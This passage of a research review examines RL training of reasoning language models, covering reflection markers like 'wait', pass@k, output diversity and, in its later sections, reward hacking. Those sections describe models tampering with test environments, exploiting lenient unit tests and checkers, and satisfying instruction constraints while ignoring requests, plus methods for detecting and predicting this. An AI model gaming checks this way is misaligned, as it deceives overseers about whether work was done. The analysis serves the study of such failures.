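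They also fine-tuned a model on the same solutions with "Next," in place of "Wait,". In the original setup, RL reduced "Next," too, but about 12% of it survived. So RL seems to have discouraged planted sentence openers in general, especially "Wait,". One possible reason is that "Wait," prompts the model to revise steps that were already right. When Kou and colleagues inserted it after a correct step in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which almost never writes the word, an LLM judge found revisions 36.2 percentage points more often than after "Next,". But this explanation is still a guess, because the judge agreed poorly with human labels on the same task ($\kappa = 0.3$) and a second, rule-based measure failed its validity check.

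The result shows that frequent use of a word before RL isn't enough to keep the model using it afterward. It is weaker evidence about verification, because the planted "Wait," probably wasn't attached to real checks, and the solution would still be correct if the word were deleted or replaced with "Next,". A fairer test of whether RL preserves inherited checking would seed solutions in which the model makes a mistake, notices it after "Wait," and fixes it. Removing the word would then also remove a signal that something useful follows.

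### Checking without "wait"

SimpleRL-Zoo's account of new verification appears to conflict with Kou and colleagues' finding that zero RL almost never introduces "wait". The two studies can be compared fairly directly because both include the same trained Mistral-24B model. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues report reflective behaviors in about half of the model's responses, while Kou and colleagues found only 7 matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens of its output. The few genuine matches were all "But wait!", written after the final answer, and the rest came from garbled text.

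Both results can be right. If the model's responses average 1,000 tokens, then 1.5 million tokens is about 1,500 responses, and roughly 750 of them could contain verification or backtracking with almost no use of "wait". The tests used different benchmarks, so this is only a rough comparison. But the model does this in its response to the problem about $a$ and $b$, where it substitutes its values, rejects them and tries others without writing "wait".

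Qwen2.5-32B is an even clearer example of the behavior occurring without the word. GPT-4o identified strong reasoning behaviors in the base model, but that model never wrote "wait" when sampled with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt. Counting "wait" would suggest that the model had no reflection for RL to amplify.

Hu and colleagues reported that reflection increased in Open-Reasoner-Zero. The final 7B and 32B models almost never use "wait", but this does not contradict that result, because the search for reflection also accepted words such as "however,".

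A passage can be judged to be verification because it looks like a check, even if it doesn't work as one. Zeng and colleagues illustrate verification in Qwen2.5-0.5B with a response that tests whether 1/5 is a root of a cubic equation. The model correctly simplifies the expression to 140/25, then writes that this equals 0 and accepts the root. Its final answer, the sum of the roots, is still correct, so a reward based only on that answer would reinforce the failed check along with the rest of the response. Some of the verification that RL amplifies may therefore not work as a check. An injected-error test on models that don't write "wait" would help to show how much, but it would need to look for any correction, not just a particular word.

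### How fine-tuning and training problems change the outcome

If RL mostly amplifies what a model already does, training that removes self-checking before RL should leave less of it to amplify. Zeng and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning Mistral-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions before RL. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, verification, backtracking and enumeration all peaked lower during RL than when RL started from the base model. After 500 steps, verification and enumeration also declined significantly late in RL.

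This fits the amplification account, since short solutions rarely show a wrong attempt followed by a correction, and training on them should make such corrections rarer in the rollouts. But SFT may also have made the rollouts less varied, which would reduce every kind of exploration. Fine-tuning on the same number of solutions that include checks would distinguish these two explanations.

Fine-tuning on general instruction data before RL also lowered the accuracy that models reached with RL. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-24B for different numbers of steps on OpenHermes-2.5, a widely used dataset that isn't limited to math, then applied the same RL to each version. The best average accuracy within 100 RL iterations was 49.6% without SFT, 48.2% after 10 steps of SFT, 44.6% after 20 and 34.4% after 1,000. They didn't report reasoning behaviors for these models, so we can't tell whether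 a loss of verification caused the lower accuracy.

SFT on long reasoning traces has nearly the opposite effect on markers. For example, some models acquired "wait" this way. Whether SFT helps or hurts therefore probably depends on whether the example responses contain the behavior that RL might later reward.

The problems used in RL can also matter. Wang and colleagues found that reflection words became more common when they trained a model on a single math problem but less common when they trained on a larger dataset. The base model's existing habits therefore don't alone determine whether reflection words become more or less common. One of the 17 runs in which "wait" stayed nearly absent also used a single problem, and that model's MATH-500 accuracy still rose from 32.8% to 72.6%.

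## Does visible reflection explain the gains in accuracy?

Reflection and accuracy can both increase during a run without one causing the other. Most of the zero-RL models that started without "wait" improved while still almost never using it, so the word itself can't be necessary for the gains. It is harder to tell whether reflection in general helps, since models may reflect mainly when a solution is already going wrong.

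### Reasoning shifts across 20 checkpoints

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested at scale whether reflection improves accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. They tested the model at 20 checkpoints, every 50 steps from step 0 to step 950. At each checkpoint, it answered every test problem 8 times at each of four temperatures, which gives 320,000 responses for the 500 problems in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had shorter runs on mathematics only, with 10 checkpoints and 160,000 responses each.

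GPT-4o labeled each response for a reasoning shift, where the model switches strategies partway through. Its labels agreed fairly well with a majority of human readers on MATH-500 (κ = 0.79). But a response counted only if it contained a verbal cue such as "wait" or "actually", so the method misses switches that lack such a cue.

Across all models and problem types, 6.31% of responses contained a shift. The table gives the results for mathematics. The fourth column is the share of responses with a shift multiplied by the accuracy of those responses.

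| Model | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without / with a shift | Responses with a shift and a correct answer | Accuracy gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 32.7% / 14.4% | 0.4% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 66.1% / 28.2% | 0.4% | 4.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.04% | 45.7% / 28.2% | 1.4% | 8.2 points |

The fourth column puts a rough ceiling on what visible shifts could have contributed. Even if every one of those correct responses would have failed without its shift, shifts would account for only 0.4 points of Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found that shifts did not become more frequent with training, so they can't explain most of the gain. (The ceiling is approximate, because the shares average over checkpoints and temperatures while the gains come from tests at temperature 0.)

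Shifts didn't become more useful either. At temperature 0.7, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses with a shift were about as accurate as those without one, or less accurate, throughout training, including at late checkpoints.

However, accuracy in these runs rose by only 4 to 8 points on mathematics and hardly at all on Rush Hour, compared with more than 30 points for Olmo 3 RL-Zero on MATH-500. The results are good evidence that these models improved without visible changes of strategy, but weaker evidence about runs in which reflection became common.

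The paper's headline comparison exaggerates the link between shifts and failure. Across all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. But about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. If shifts had made no difference within any of the three problem types, accuracy would still have been about 5% with a shift and 16% without. So mixing easy and hard tasks accounts for roughly 11 points of the 14-point gap.

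In mathematics, the accuracy gap between responses with and without a shift was 18 points. It shrank to about 8 points in a comparison of responses to the same problem that controlled for temperature. The crossword results are too unstable to use. Two analyses cover the same 83,200 responses, but responses with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate in one and 6.2 points less accurate in the other. The share of DeepSeek-R1 responses with a shift is also inconsistent. It is 4.96% in one table but between 0.00% and 0.25% in the text.

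d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also define a stricter "Aha!" moment for a given problem and checkpoint. The model must have mostly failed the problem at every earlier checkpoint and rarely shifted strategy on it. At the current checkpoint, shifts must also go with higher accuracy:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shift}) - P(\text{correct}) > \delta$$

Such moments were very rare even with lenient thresholds, and some of the few found may be due to luck. If the model answers a problem 8 times, and the only correct response is also the only one with a shift, the left side is $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$.

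### Why reflective responses can look worse

Comparing responses to the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but not for differences between attempts. Suppose a model tries one problem 100 times and makes an early mistake in 50 attempts. It re-checks 20 of those and repairs 6. It also re-checks 5 of the 50 attempts without a mistake and leaves them unchanged. The 25 attempts with a re-check are then 44% correct (11 of 25), and the 75 without are 60% correct (45 of 75). This 16-point gap makes re-checking look harmful, even though it raised overall accuracy from 50% to 56%.

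The negative association in mathematics could therefore occur even if shifts help a little. But it is evidence against shifts usually rescuing a failing attempt, because if they did, responses with a shift should succeed more than 14% of the time.

An intervention avoids this selection problem because the researcher chooses which responses the model reconsiders. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On the second pass, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The gain was only 0.45 points on crosswords and close to zero on Rush Hour.

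Prompting the model to reconsider can help in mathematics, even though its spontaneous shifts seldom end in a correct answer. But the added sentence also asks the model to think step by step, and some of the gain may come from that. The other wordings the researchers tried all asked the model to reconsider, so a neutral phrase in the same place would be a better control.

### R1-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero

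R1-Zero is more relevant to DeepSeek's original claim, since its responses contain much more reflection. Liu and colleagues took MATH questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts. They sampled 100 new responses to each and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

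That is weaker than a finding that reflection doesn't help, because the reflective responses did better in slightly more than half of the comparisons. Questions that R1-Zero always solves also count as "no more accurate", although no difference could appear there. The comparison has the same selection problem as before, since R1-Zero may reflect more after it has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude only that reflection doesn't necessarily imply higher accuracy when the finished model answers questions. They leave open whether it helped during training by making the model explore more.

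Open-Reasoner-Zero's curves also can't show whether reflection explains the gains in accuracy. The curve for correct reflective responses shows only their average length, not how many reflective responses were wrong. If 100 responses contain a reflection marker, the curve could look the same whether 90 or 10 of them were correct.

A useful record would count correct and wrong responses at each step, both with and without reflection. The project's software could evidently have produced these counts, because it had to identify both reflection and correctness to draw the curve. The counts would still show only an association between the two.

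### Does "wait" follow real errors?

Kou and colleagues ran an injected-error test on Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which removes part of the selection problem because the researchers choose where the error goes. Sensitivity ($d'$) rose from 0.77 to 1.29 over the run, so "wait" became more closely associated with errors.

The test also yields a second quantity, the criterion $c$, which measures how readily the model writes the word at all:

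$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big]$$

A lower $c$ means that the model uses the word more freely.

The base model's hit rate of 47.1% and false-alarm rate of 19.9% convert to z-scores of −0.07 and −0.85, so $c$ is about 0.46. The final model's rates of 73.7% and 25.4% convert to 0.63 and −0.66, so $c$ falls to 0.01.

Sensitivity and the criterion both changed, and the word became a better signal of errors as well as a more common one. If only the criterion had moved, hits would have risen to about 65% and false alarms to about 35%. If only sensitivity had changed, hits would have reached about 57% while false alarms fell to about 13%. Kou and colleagues had predicted before the main run that the word would lose its connection to errors, and this result contradicts their prediction.

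A better signal can still be wrong most of the time. If 1 step in 10 contained an error, then by Bayes' rule a "wait" would follow an error about 21% of the time in the base model and about 24% in the final model. The word would still mostly appear after correct steps, because correct steps are much more common. This fits the final model's tendency to write "wait" before restating values that were already right.

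RL changed sensitivity much less in the runs that began after SFT. For this comparison, Kou and colleagues used a broader measure that counts any revision marker ("hmm", "actually" and so on) as well as "wait". Sensitivity rose from 0.57 to 1.09 in RL-Zero and from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7B Think model, but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32B Think model. The 32B model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.0%.

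The test measures whether the model reacts to an error, not whether it then fixes the error. Some of RL-Zero's gain in accuracy could plausibly come from catching more mistakes, but estimating how much would require also scoring the final answers to the altered solutions to see how often a "wait" leads to a repair.

Other evidence suggests that the marker contributes little by itself. Kou and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which suppressing such words only slightly reduced the accuracy of RL-trained models. They also ran their own experiment with planted sentence openers. In the version with the longer response limit, a model seeded with "Wait," improved from 43.9% to 68.2% during RL as the word disappeared, while one seeded with "Next," improved from 40.2% to 66.6%. These results don't rule out a benefit from checking, since a model can check its work without a marker.

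### What pass@k can show

A different approach ignores the text of the reasoning and asks which problems a model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark score averages this over problems. In practice, researchers sample $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones and use

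$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which avoids the bias of inserting an estimated $p$ into the first formula.

The dispute is about whether the base model catches up as $k$ grows, as it should if RL only makes existing solutions more likely.

Zeng and colleagues argue from their Mistral-24B run that RL added new capability. Besides the 13- to 30-point lead at values of $k$ up to 128, they report that pass@1 overtook the base model's pass@8 during training. Pass@8 also rose, and the gap between pass@1 and pass@8 widened to more than 30 points by iteration 100. If RL had only made the model pick the best of what it could already produce in 8 attempts, pass@1 should have approached a fairly fixed pass@8.

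Yue and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Base models outperform RL-trained ones when both get a large number of samples, according to the summary of the result in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), so the base models solved some problems that the trained ones no longer did.

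Both results can hold, partly because the base model may only overtake the trained one beyond the largest $k$ tested. For example, a trained model might always solve 70% of the problems and never solve the rest, while the base model can solve 90% of the problems, each with probability $p$ per attempt. If $p$ is 0.1, the base model overtakes at $k = 15$. If $p$ is 0.01, it overtakes at $k = 150$, so a plot that ends at 128 shows the trained model ahead throughout. The Mistral-24B curves don't rule out a crossing at larger $k$, although a 13-point gap would have to close first.

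The comparison also depends on the base model. Yue and colleagues worked mostly with Qwen2.5 models, which tend to answer questions readily before any RL. Mistral-24B's base model sometimes fails to attempt the problem. If it makes a real attempt only a quarter of the time, it needs about four times as many samples to reach the same pass@k, and part of the trained model's lead comes from learning to respond properly. The base model's measured ability also depends heavily on how it is tested. It scored 43.6% on MATH-500 when Zeng and colleagues always took the most likely token, but 21.4% in the tests by Kou and colleagues. A comparison that gave the base model its best prompt would be much more convincing.

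The number of attempts a base model needs to match its trained descendants depends on the benchmark. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of problems in a single attempt and Think solved 93%, but within 16 attempts the base model and all its trained descendants solved 94–97%. A benchmark this easy leaves little room for a difference at large $k$. The Mistral-24B result averages AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which are harder but small, so a few problems can move the score noticeably. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would hit the right one within 128 attempts about 12% of the time, and pass@k at large $k$ can count such guesses as solutions.

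This dispute doesn't directly settle whether reflection helps, because reflection could explain a large gain in ordinary accuracy without enlarging the set of problems the model can solve. Suppose a model learns to try up to four independent approaches within one response and always recognizes a correct one. If each approach has a $p = 0.1$ chance of being correct, the model's pass@1 rises from 10% to 34%, which is the base model's pass@4. The base model would still match it if given four times as many responses.

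### Where Olmo 3 loses diversity

Repeated sampling helps only if the samples differ, so a loss of diversity is one reason a trained model might fall behind at large $k$. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 models at the 7B scale, including the endpoints of each training stage, on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt, converted each into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured the average distance between pairs. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Instruct is Ai2's version for direct answers, trained from the Think model's SFT checkpoint.

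| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of output diversity came before RL, during fine-tuning on reasoning traces from two teacher models. Comparing only the base model and the finished Think model would therefore make RL look responsible for that loss. But RL can also reduce diversity a lot on a particular task. On GSM8K, Instruct's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

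RL-Zero's 93% is only partly reassuring, because its models hardly improved on GSM8K in the same tests. Their single-attempt accuracy ranged from about 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model. By contrast, RL-Zero's math model improved from 52% to 85% on MATH-500 when Kou and colleagues tested it with its training prompt. The prompts or sampling settings may have hidden much of what RL changed, including any loss of diversity.

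Some of the loss of diversity is a loss of errors, since wrong answers can differ in many ways. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. Between 57% and 64% of the reduction remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Correct solutions in mathematics therefore did become more alike. For Think, this applies only to its final solutions, because they removed its reasoning traces before measuring.

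The loss has practical effects. Taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's, which had little room left to improve. On HumanEval, Think beat Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but lost with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). The pass@k dispute is about this kind of crossing, though here it occurs between two trained models from the same base.

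As of 2026, the evidence mostly favors the view that RL with verifiable rewards makes existing abilities more reliable, which is also how Kou and colleagues summarize the earlier literature. The best counterexample is *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, the artificial-grammar study in which RL produced new shortcuts. Natural-language runs lack such a clean test, but Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints would allow a better one than stage endpoints do. Measuring pass@k and diversity at the same steps, with a prompt the base model can follow and several hundred samples per problem, would show whether the model gains new solutions before it loses old ones.

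## How does reward exploitation appear in training records?

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when a model finds a way to earn reward without doing its task. A rising reward curve usually suggests that the model is getting better at the task, so the sign of exploitation in a training record is a reward that rises while a separate measure of the intended task stays flat or falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when training raises a verifier's reward while lowering correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, distinguishes a plateau, where the true reward stalls, from divergence, where it declines.

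### Why the reward curve isn't enough

In an invented example, two runs each sample 1,000 rollouts at the start and 1,000 at the end, and the checker never rejects a correct answer.

| | Start, both runs | End, run A | End, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts that earn reward | 390 | 685 | 350 |
| Wrong rollouts that earn reward | 10 | 15 | 350 |
| Training reward | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| True accuracy | 39% | 68.5% | 35% |

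The two runs have the same training reward, but accuracy nearly doubled in run A and fell in run B. Re-grading 50 rewarded rollouts from the end of each run would distinguish them, since about 1 would be wrong in run A and about 25 in run B. This requires a more reliable grader than the one in the training loop, and either stored rollouts or a checkpoint that can produce new ones.

A control run also helps identify reward exploitation, because true performance can fall for other reasons, such as a learning rate that is too high. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training on a deliberately lenient reward with training on an exact one. The lenient reward lowered true performance relative to the exact reward in every replication run, and significantly in most.

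Reward can also rise for innocent reasons while accuracy stays flat, so this pattern is evidence of exploitation only if the checker is rewarding wrong responses. Suppose a model solves half its problems throughout training, but the checker at first accepts only 70% of its correct answers because of their notation. If the model learns the expected notation and the checker then accepts 95%, reward rises from 35% to 47.5% with no change in accuracy.

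### Can a model exploit a correctness-only reward in mathematics?

Hu and colleagues claim that Open-Reasoner-Zero's minimal reward "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". They also excluded multiple-choice and proof problems, which their reward rule couldn't score reliably.

Research on answer checkers mostly supports a weaker version of the claim. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based math checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. These errors slow learning by withholding reward from correct answers, and they can produce the innocent pattern above, but they don't reward wrong answers.

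*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) provides the most direct test of reward exploitation. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled responses to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o grade them as an independent reference. With a rule-based checker, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. With a small language model fine-tuned as a verifier, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 iterations, and those grades fell steeply towards the end. The rule-based result is fairly good evidence for Hu and colleagues' choice of reward, although it comes from a different run and GPT-4o sometimes grades incorrectly.

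Simple rules can still accept wrong answers, so "no room" is too strong. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a checker configuration that accepts slightly wrong answers when the reference answer is large. This fault may not affect Open-Reasoner-Zero. Held-out benchmarks wouldn't necessarily reveal such a fault, because an error shared by the training and test checkers would raise both scores.

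The claim also depends on the intended task. If the task requires valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through invalid steps earns reward it shouldn't, however simple the rule is. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave such an answer when it relied on a false root.

### Weak tests for code

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects training on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about 3 tests each. One group of models earned reward by passing these tests. A second group trained on the same 250 problems with the same five random seeds, but had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and trained for 400 steps.

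The original tests inflated training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out problems, the two groups ended only 0.20 points apart (90% confidence interval, −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded responses in the first group that the larger tests rejected. About 48% were wrong, and the rest were rejected because of problems with the tests.

The rewards for wrong programs are errors, but probably not the result of learned exploitation. The share of falsely rewarded programs was at its long-run level within the first few steps and didn't grow, even when training ran twice as long. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. A gap between reward and true performance means that the checker is too lenient, and growth in that gap suggests that training is exploiting the leniency. Zhang found the same main patterns in two other model families, but all three models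 were small (1–1.5 billion parameters), and larger models or longer runs could behave differently.

An ordinary checker can also produce a growing gap between reward and true performance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a logical rule from labeled examples, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule predicted. Models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and the gap began at about step 250.

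### Instruction following in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues report that during training of Olmo 3's 7B Think model, the rewards for math, instruction following and general chat all rose, while the code reward fluctuated. They interpret the curves as a sign that both specialized skills and overall response quality improved. The curves alone can't confirm this, because they show the same rewards the model was trained on.

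In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested released Olmo 3 models on IFBench. Its prompts combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The program doesn't check whether the response answers the request. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro satisfied the five-number constraint with little more than a list of five numbers, and the program gave the response full credit.

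In all three matched pairs of Olmo 3 models, the RL model satisfied more constraints than the DPO model before it, but LLM judges rated its responses lower. This is probably the best evidence of reward exploitation in an ordinary released run, and Yoon and colleagues call it "consistent with" reward hacking. But Olmo 3's RL also covered other tasks, which might have lowered response quality. Awkward constraints may also make good answers harder to write, so a model that satisfies more of them might lose some quality without exploiting the reward.

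On average, training five model configurations only on constraint satisfaction raised IFBench scores from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 on a 10-point scale. Training the same models with a modified reward, which also took into account how likely the response was given the request alone, raised constraint satisfaction less, to 34.6%, and left quality about the same, at 4.59.

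On prompts that the models newly passed, response quality fell by 2.05 points under the original reward but by only 0.28 under the modified one. Models can therefore learn to satisfy constraints without a large loss of quality. The comparison slightly favors the modified reward, because models trained with it passed fewer prompts and may have newly passed mainly the easier ones.

The pairs in Olmo 3 show only the state before and after RL. Running the same test on the intermediate checkpoints would show whether quality fell steadily or only after the easy gains in constraint satisfaction had run out.

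Olmo 3's chat reward needs a similar check because it comes from a language model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge used in training with a panel of stronger models. On medical questions, the panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly credited as the training judge, with no upward trend. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share grew from 39% to 65%. Re-grading responses from Olmo 3's checkpoints with a stronger panel would show how much of the rise in its chat reward was real.

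### Countdown-Code: a planted loophole

The results above for mathematics, code, logic and instruction following come from ordinary checkers, whose flaws were unintentional. Other researchers plant a loophole so they know what exploitation looks like and can watch for it from the first step. These experiments give much clearer measurements but provide little evidence about how often ordinary runs contain a loophole as easy to use.

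*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models an arithmetic puzzle inside a small coding environment. A model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the environment so that the tests pass anyway. It trains on a proxy reward, which is 1 if the tests pass. The true reward, used only for evaluation, is 1 if the solution is right for the original puzzle. A response exploits the reward when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

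Of eight instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained using GRPO without additional SFT, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the reward. Their true reward stopped improving around the time exploitation began. The other six models got better at the actual puzzle.

The researchers then tested whether SFT could change this for the six models. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. After SFT on this data, the models still almost never exploited the reward. During RL, however, exploitation rose to 80–90% of responses in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and their true reward fell.

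In its final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the reward in 96.3% of responses when it always chose its most likely token. Its proxy reward was therefore at least 96.3%, and its true reward at most 3.7%. At temperature 1.0, the exploitation rate was 85.0%.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples before SFT, exploitation stayed near zero in this model and true reward reached about 0.78. This is strong evidence that those few examples caused the exploitation. But they did not have the same effect on every model. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to exploit the reward, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% exploitation. The paper's statement that larger models converge to nearly 100% exploitation after SFT with cheating examples is therefore too broad.

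The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, 100 bad ones (5%) brought Llama-3.2-3B to an exploitation rate of about 80%, whereas roughly 190 among 15,599 had left it below 20%. More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% with no SFT but only about 19% after SFT with 5% bad examples. The 95% of examples that solved the puzzle honestly may have kept the rate down, although the two experiments weren't designed for this comparison.

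Khalifa and colleagues also tested three models on ordinary programming problems. They used another language model to identify solutions that exploited the visible tests, and calculated what share these made up of all solutions that passed those tests. On HumanEval, the share rose from 3% before SFT and RL to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL. On LeetCode problems, the final shares were lower, at 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10% for the other two.

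These results suggest that the tendency transfers beyond the puzzle, since exploiting visible tests is a different technique from the one that worked in training. But the share of passing solutions that exploit the tests can also rise when a model gets worse at programming. If 60 solutions pass legitimately and 5 pass by exploiting the tests, the share is 7.7%, but it rises to 20% if the number of legitimate passes drops to 20. Also reporting exploits as a share of all attempts would separate the two effects.

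### SimHack: predicting onset before training

Repeating a run many times shows how much the onset of exploitation varies. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with two planted loopholes. The first let the model influence its own tests, and they studied it in 305 runs across 31 settings. The second rewarded solutions tailored to the visible examples, and they studied it in 20 runs, 10 for each model. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the loophole.

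For the loophole involving tests, the definition of exploitation includes failed attempts and some correct solutions that came with harmful tests. Onset is therefore the step at which the behavior starts, and true performance may not start falling at that step.

A higher rate of exploitation before RL didn't always lead to an earlier onset. Onset depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. It tended to come earlier with more rollouts per problem. RL can directly reinforce a behavior only once it appears, and a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses has about a 23% chance of appearing in a batch of 256, compared with 64% in a batch of 1,024.

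To predict onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks three probabilities for each training problem: a correct response, an exploit, or anything else. It samples outcomes from these probabilities and then updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

$S_t$ contains the probabilities at step $t$, and $B_t$ contains the sampled outcomes. $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones, including those that spread from one problem to another. Both terms were fitted to 10 runs of the 0.6B model and then used to make predictions for eight unseen training recipes on the 4B model.

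The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its predicted order of the recipes correlated with the real order at 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset; the researchers recorded the last step for such runs. Without that recipe, the simulator was still more accurate, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the real runs.

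The simulator also helped to choose four problem orders that delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. This is an impressive result for planning a run with a known loophole, but the simulator is trained on runs with the same loophole and problem set, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has identified.

The 325 runs produced over 19.3 million rollouts, and the researchers recorded the text, reward and behavior label of each. The large open reasoning runs don't list this kind of archive among their releases, and Deng and colleagues didn't release theirs with their October 2026 paper either. One table describes the data as "released", but they say in the appendix that they plan to publish it in a future revision.

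### Signals inside the model

Exploitation can also leave traces in a model's activations. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on coding problems where the models could tamper with the tests. To find a "shortcut" direction, they wrote pairs of ordinary sentences that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference in activations across pairs. They then used this direction to score each rollout.

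The average score rose with exploitation and stayed flat in control runs without the loophole. A randomly chosen exploiting rollout would score higher than a non-exploiting one about 97% of the time, compared with 51–57% for control directions such as formality. The direction hardly changed during RL, so researchers could extract it once from the starting model and apply it to later checkpoints. The evidence does not show that the score rises before exploitation does, so it may not give an early warning.

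These runs also show why onset depends on the measure. Both models often tried to tamper with the tests from the first step, but most attempts failed, and the models largely stopped trying after about 10 steps. Around step 25 they returned to tampering with a method that worked. The behavior therefore begins at the start of training if onset is measured by attempts, but around step 25 if it is measured by reward. Wu and Tang found the same three phases in five random seeds for each model. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the models returned to tampering sooner, which suggests that a lack of reward from honest solutions helped cause the return.

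### Why some errors grow and others don't

Zhang's false rewards stayed at their initial level, while RL greatly increased exploitation in Countdown-Code. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests that the difference may depend on how many problems accept the same wrong behavior. Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, what it learns on one problem affects the others.

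A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose an exploit works on a share $u$ of the problems, and the model's average reward is $V$ on each. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the exploit has an advantage of $1-V$ where it works and $-V$ where it fails. If the model tries it equally often on every problem and the updates carry over equally, the average push is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

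When the average reward is 0.5, an exploit that works on every problem scores 0.5 above average, so training reinforces it. An exploit that works on only 1 problem in 64 scores about 0.48 below average overall, so training discourages it.

Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems and rewarded some wrong answers as well as the right ones. Wrong answers initially accounted for about 13% of the rewarded probability. After training, their share fell to 2.5% when each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, but ended at 16% when it worked on all of them. The rise to 16% is within the experiment's margin of error, but tripling the learning rate produced a rise of 60 percentage points. At the highest learning rates, the share grew even when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, so the number of problems affected isn't the only factor.

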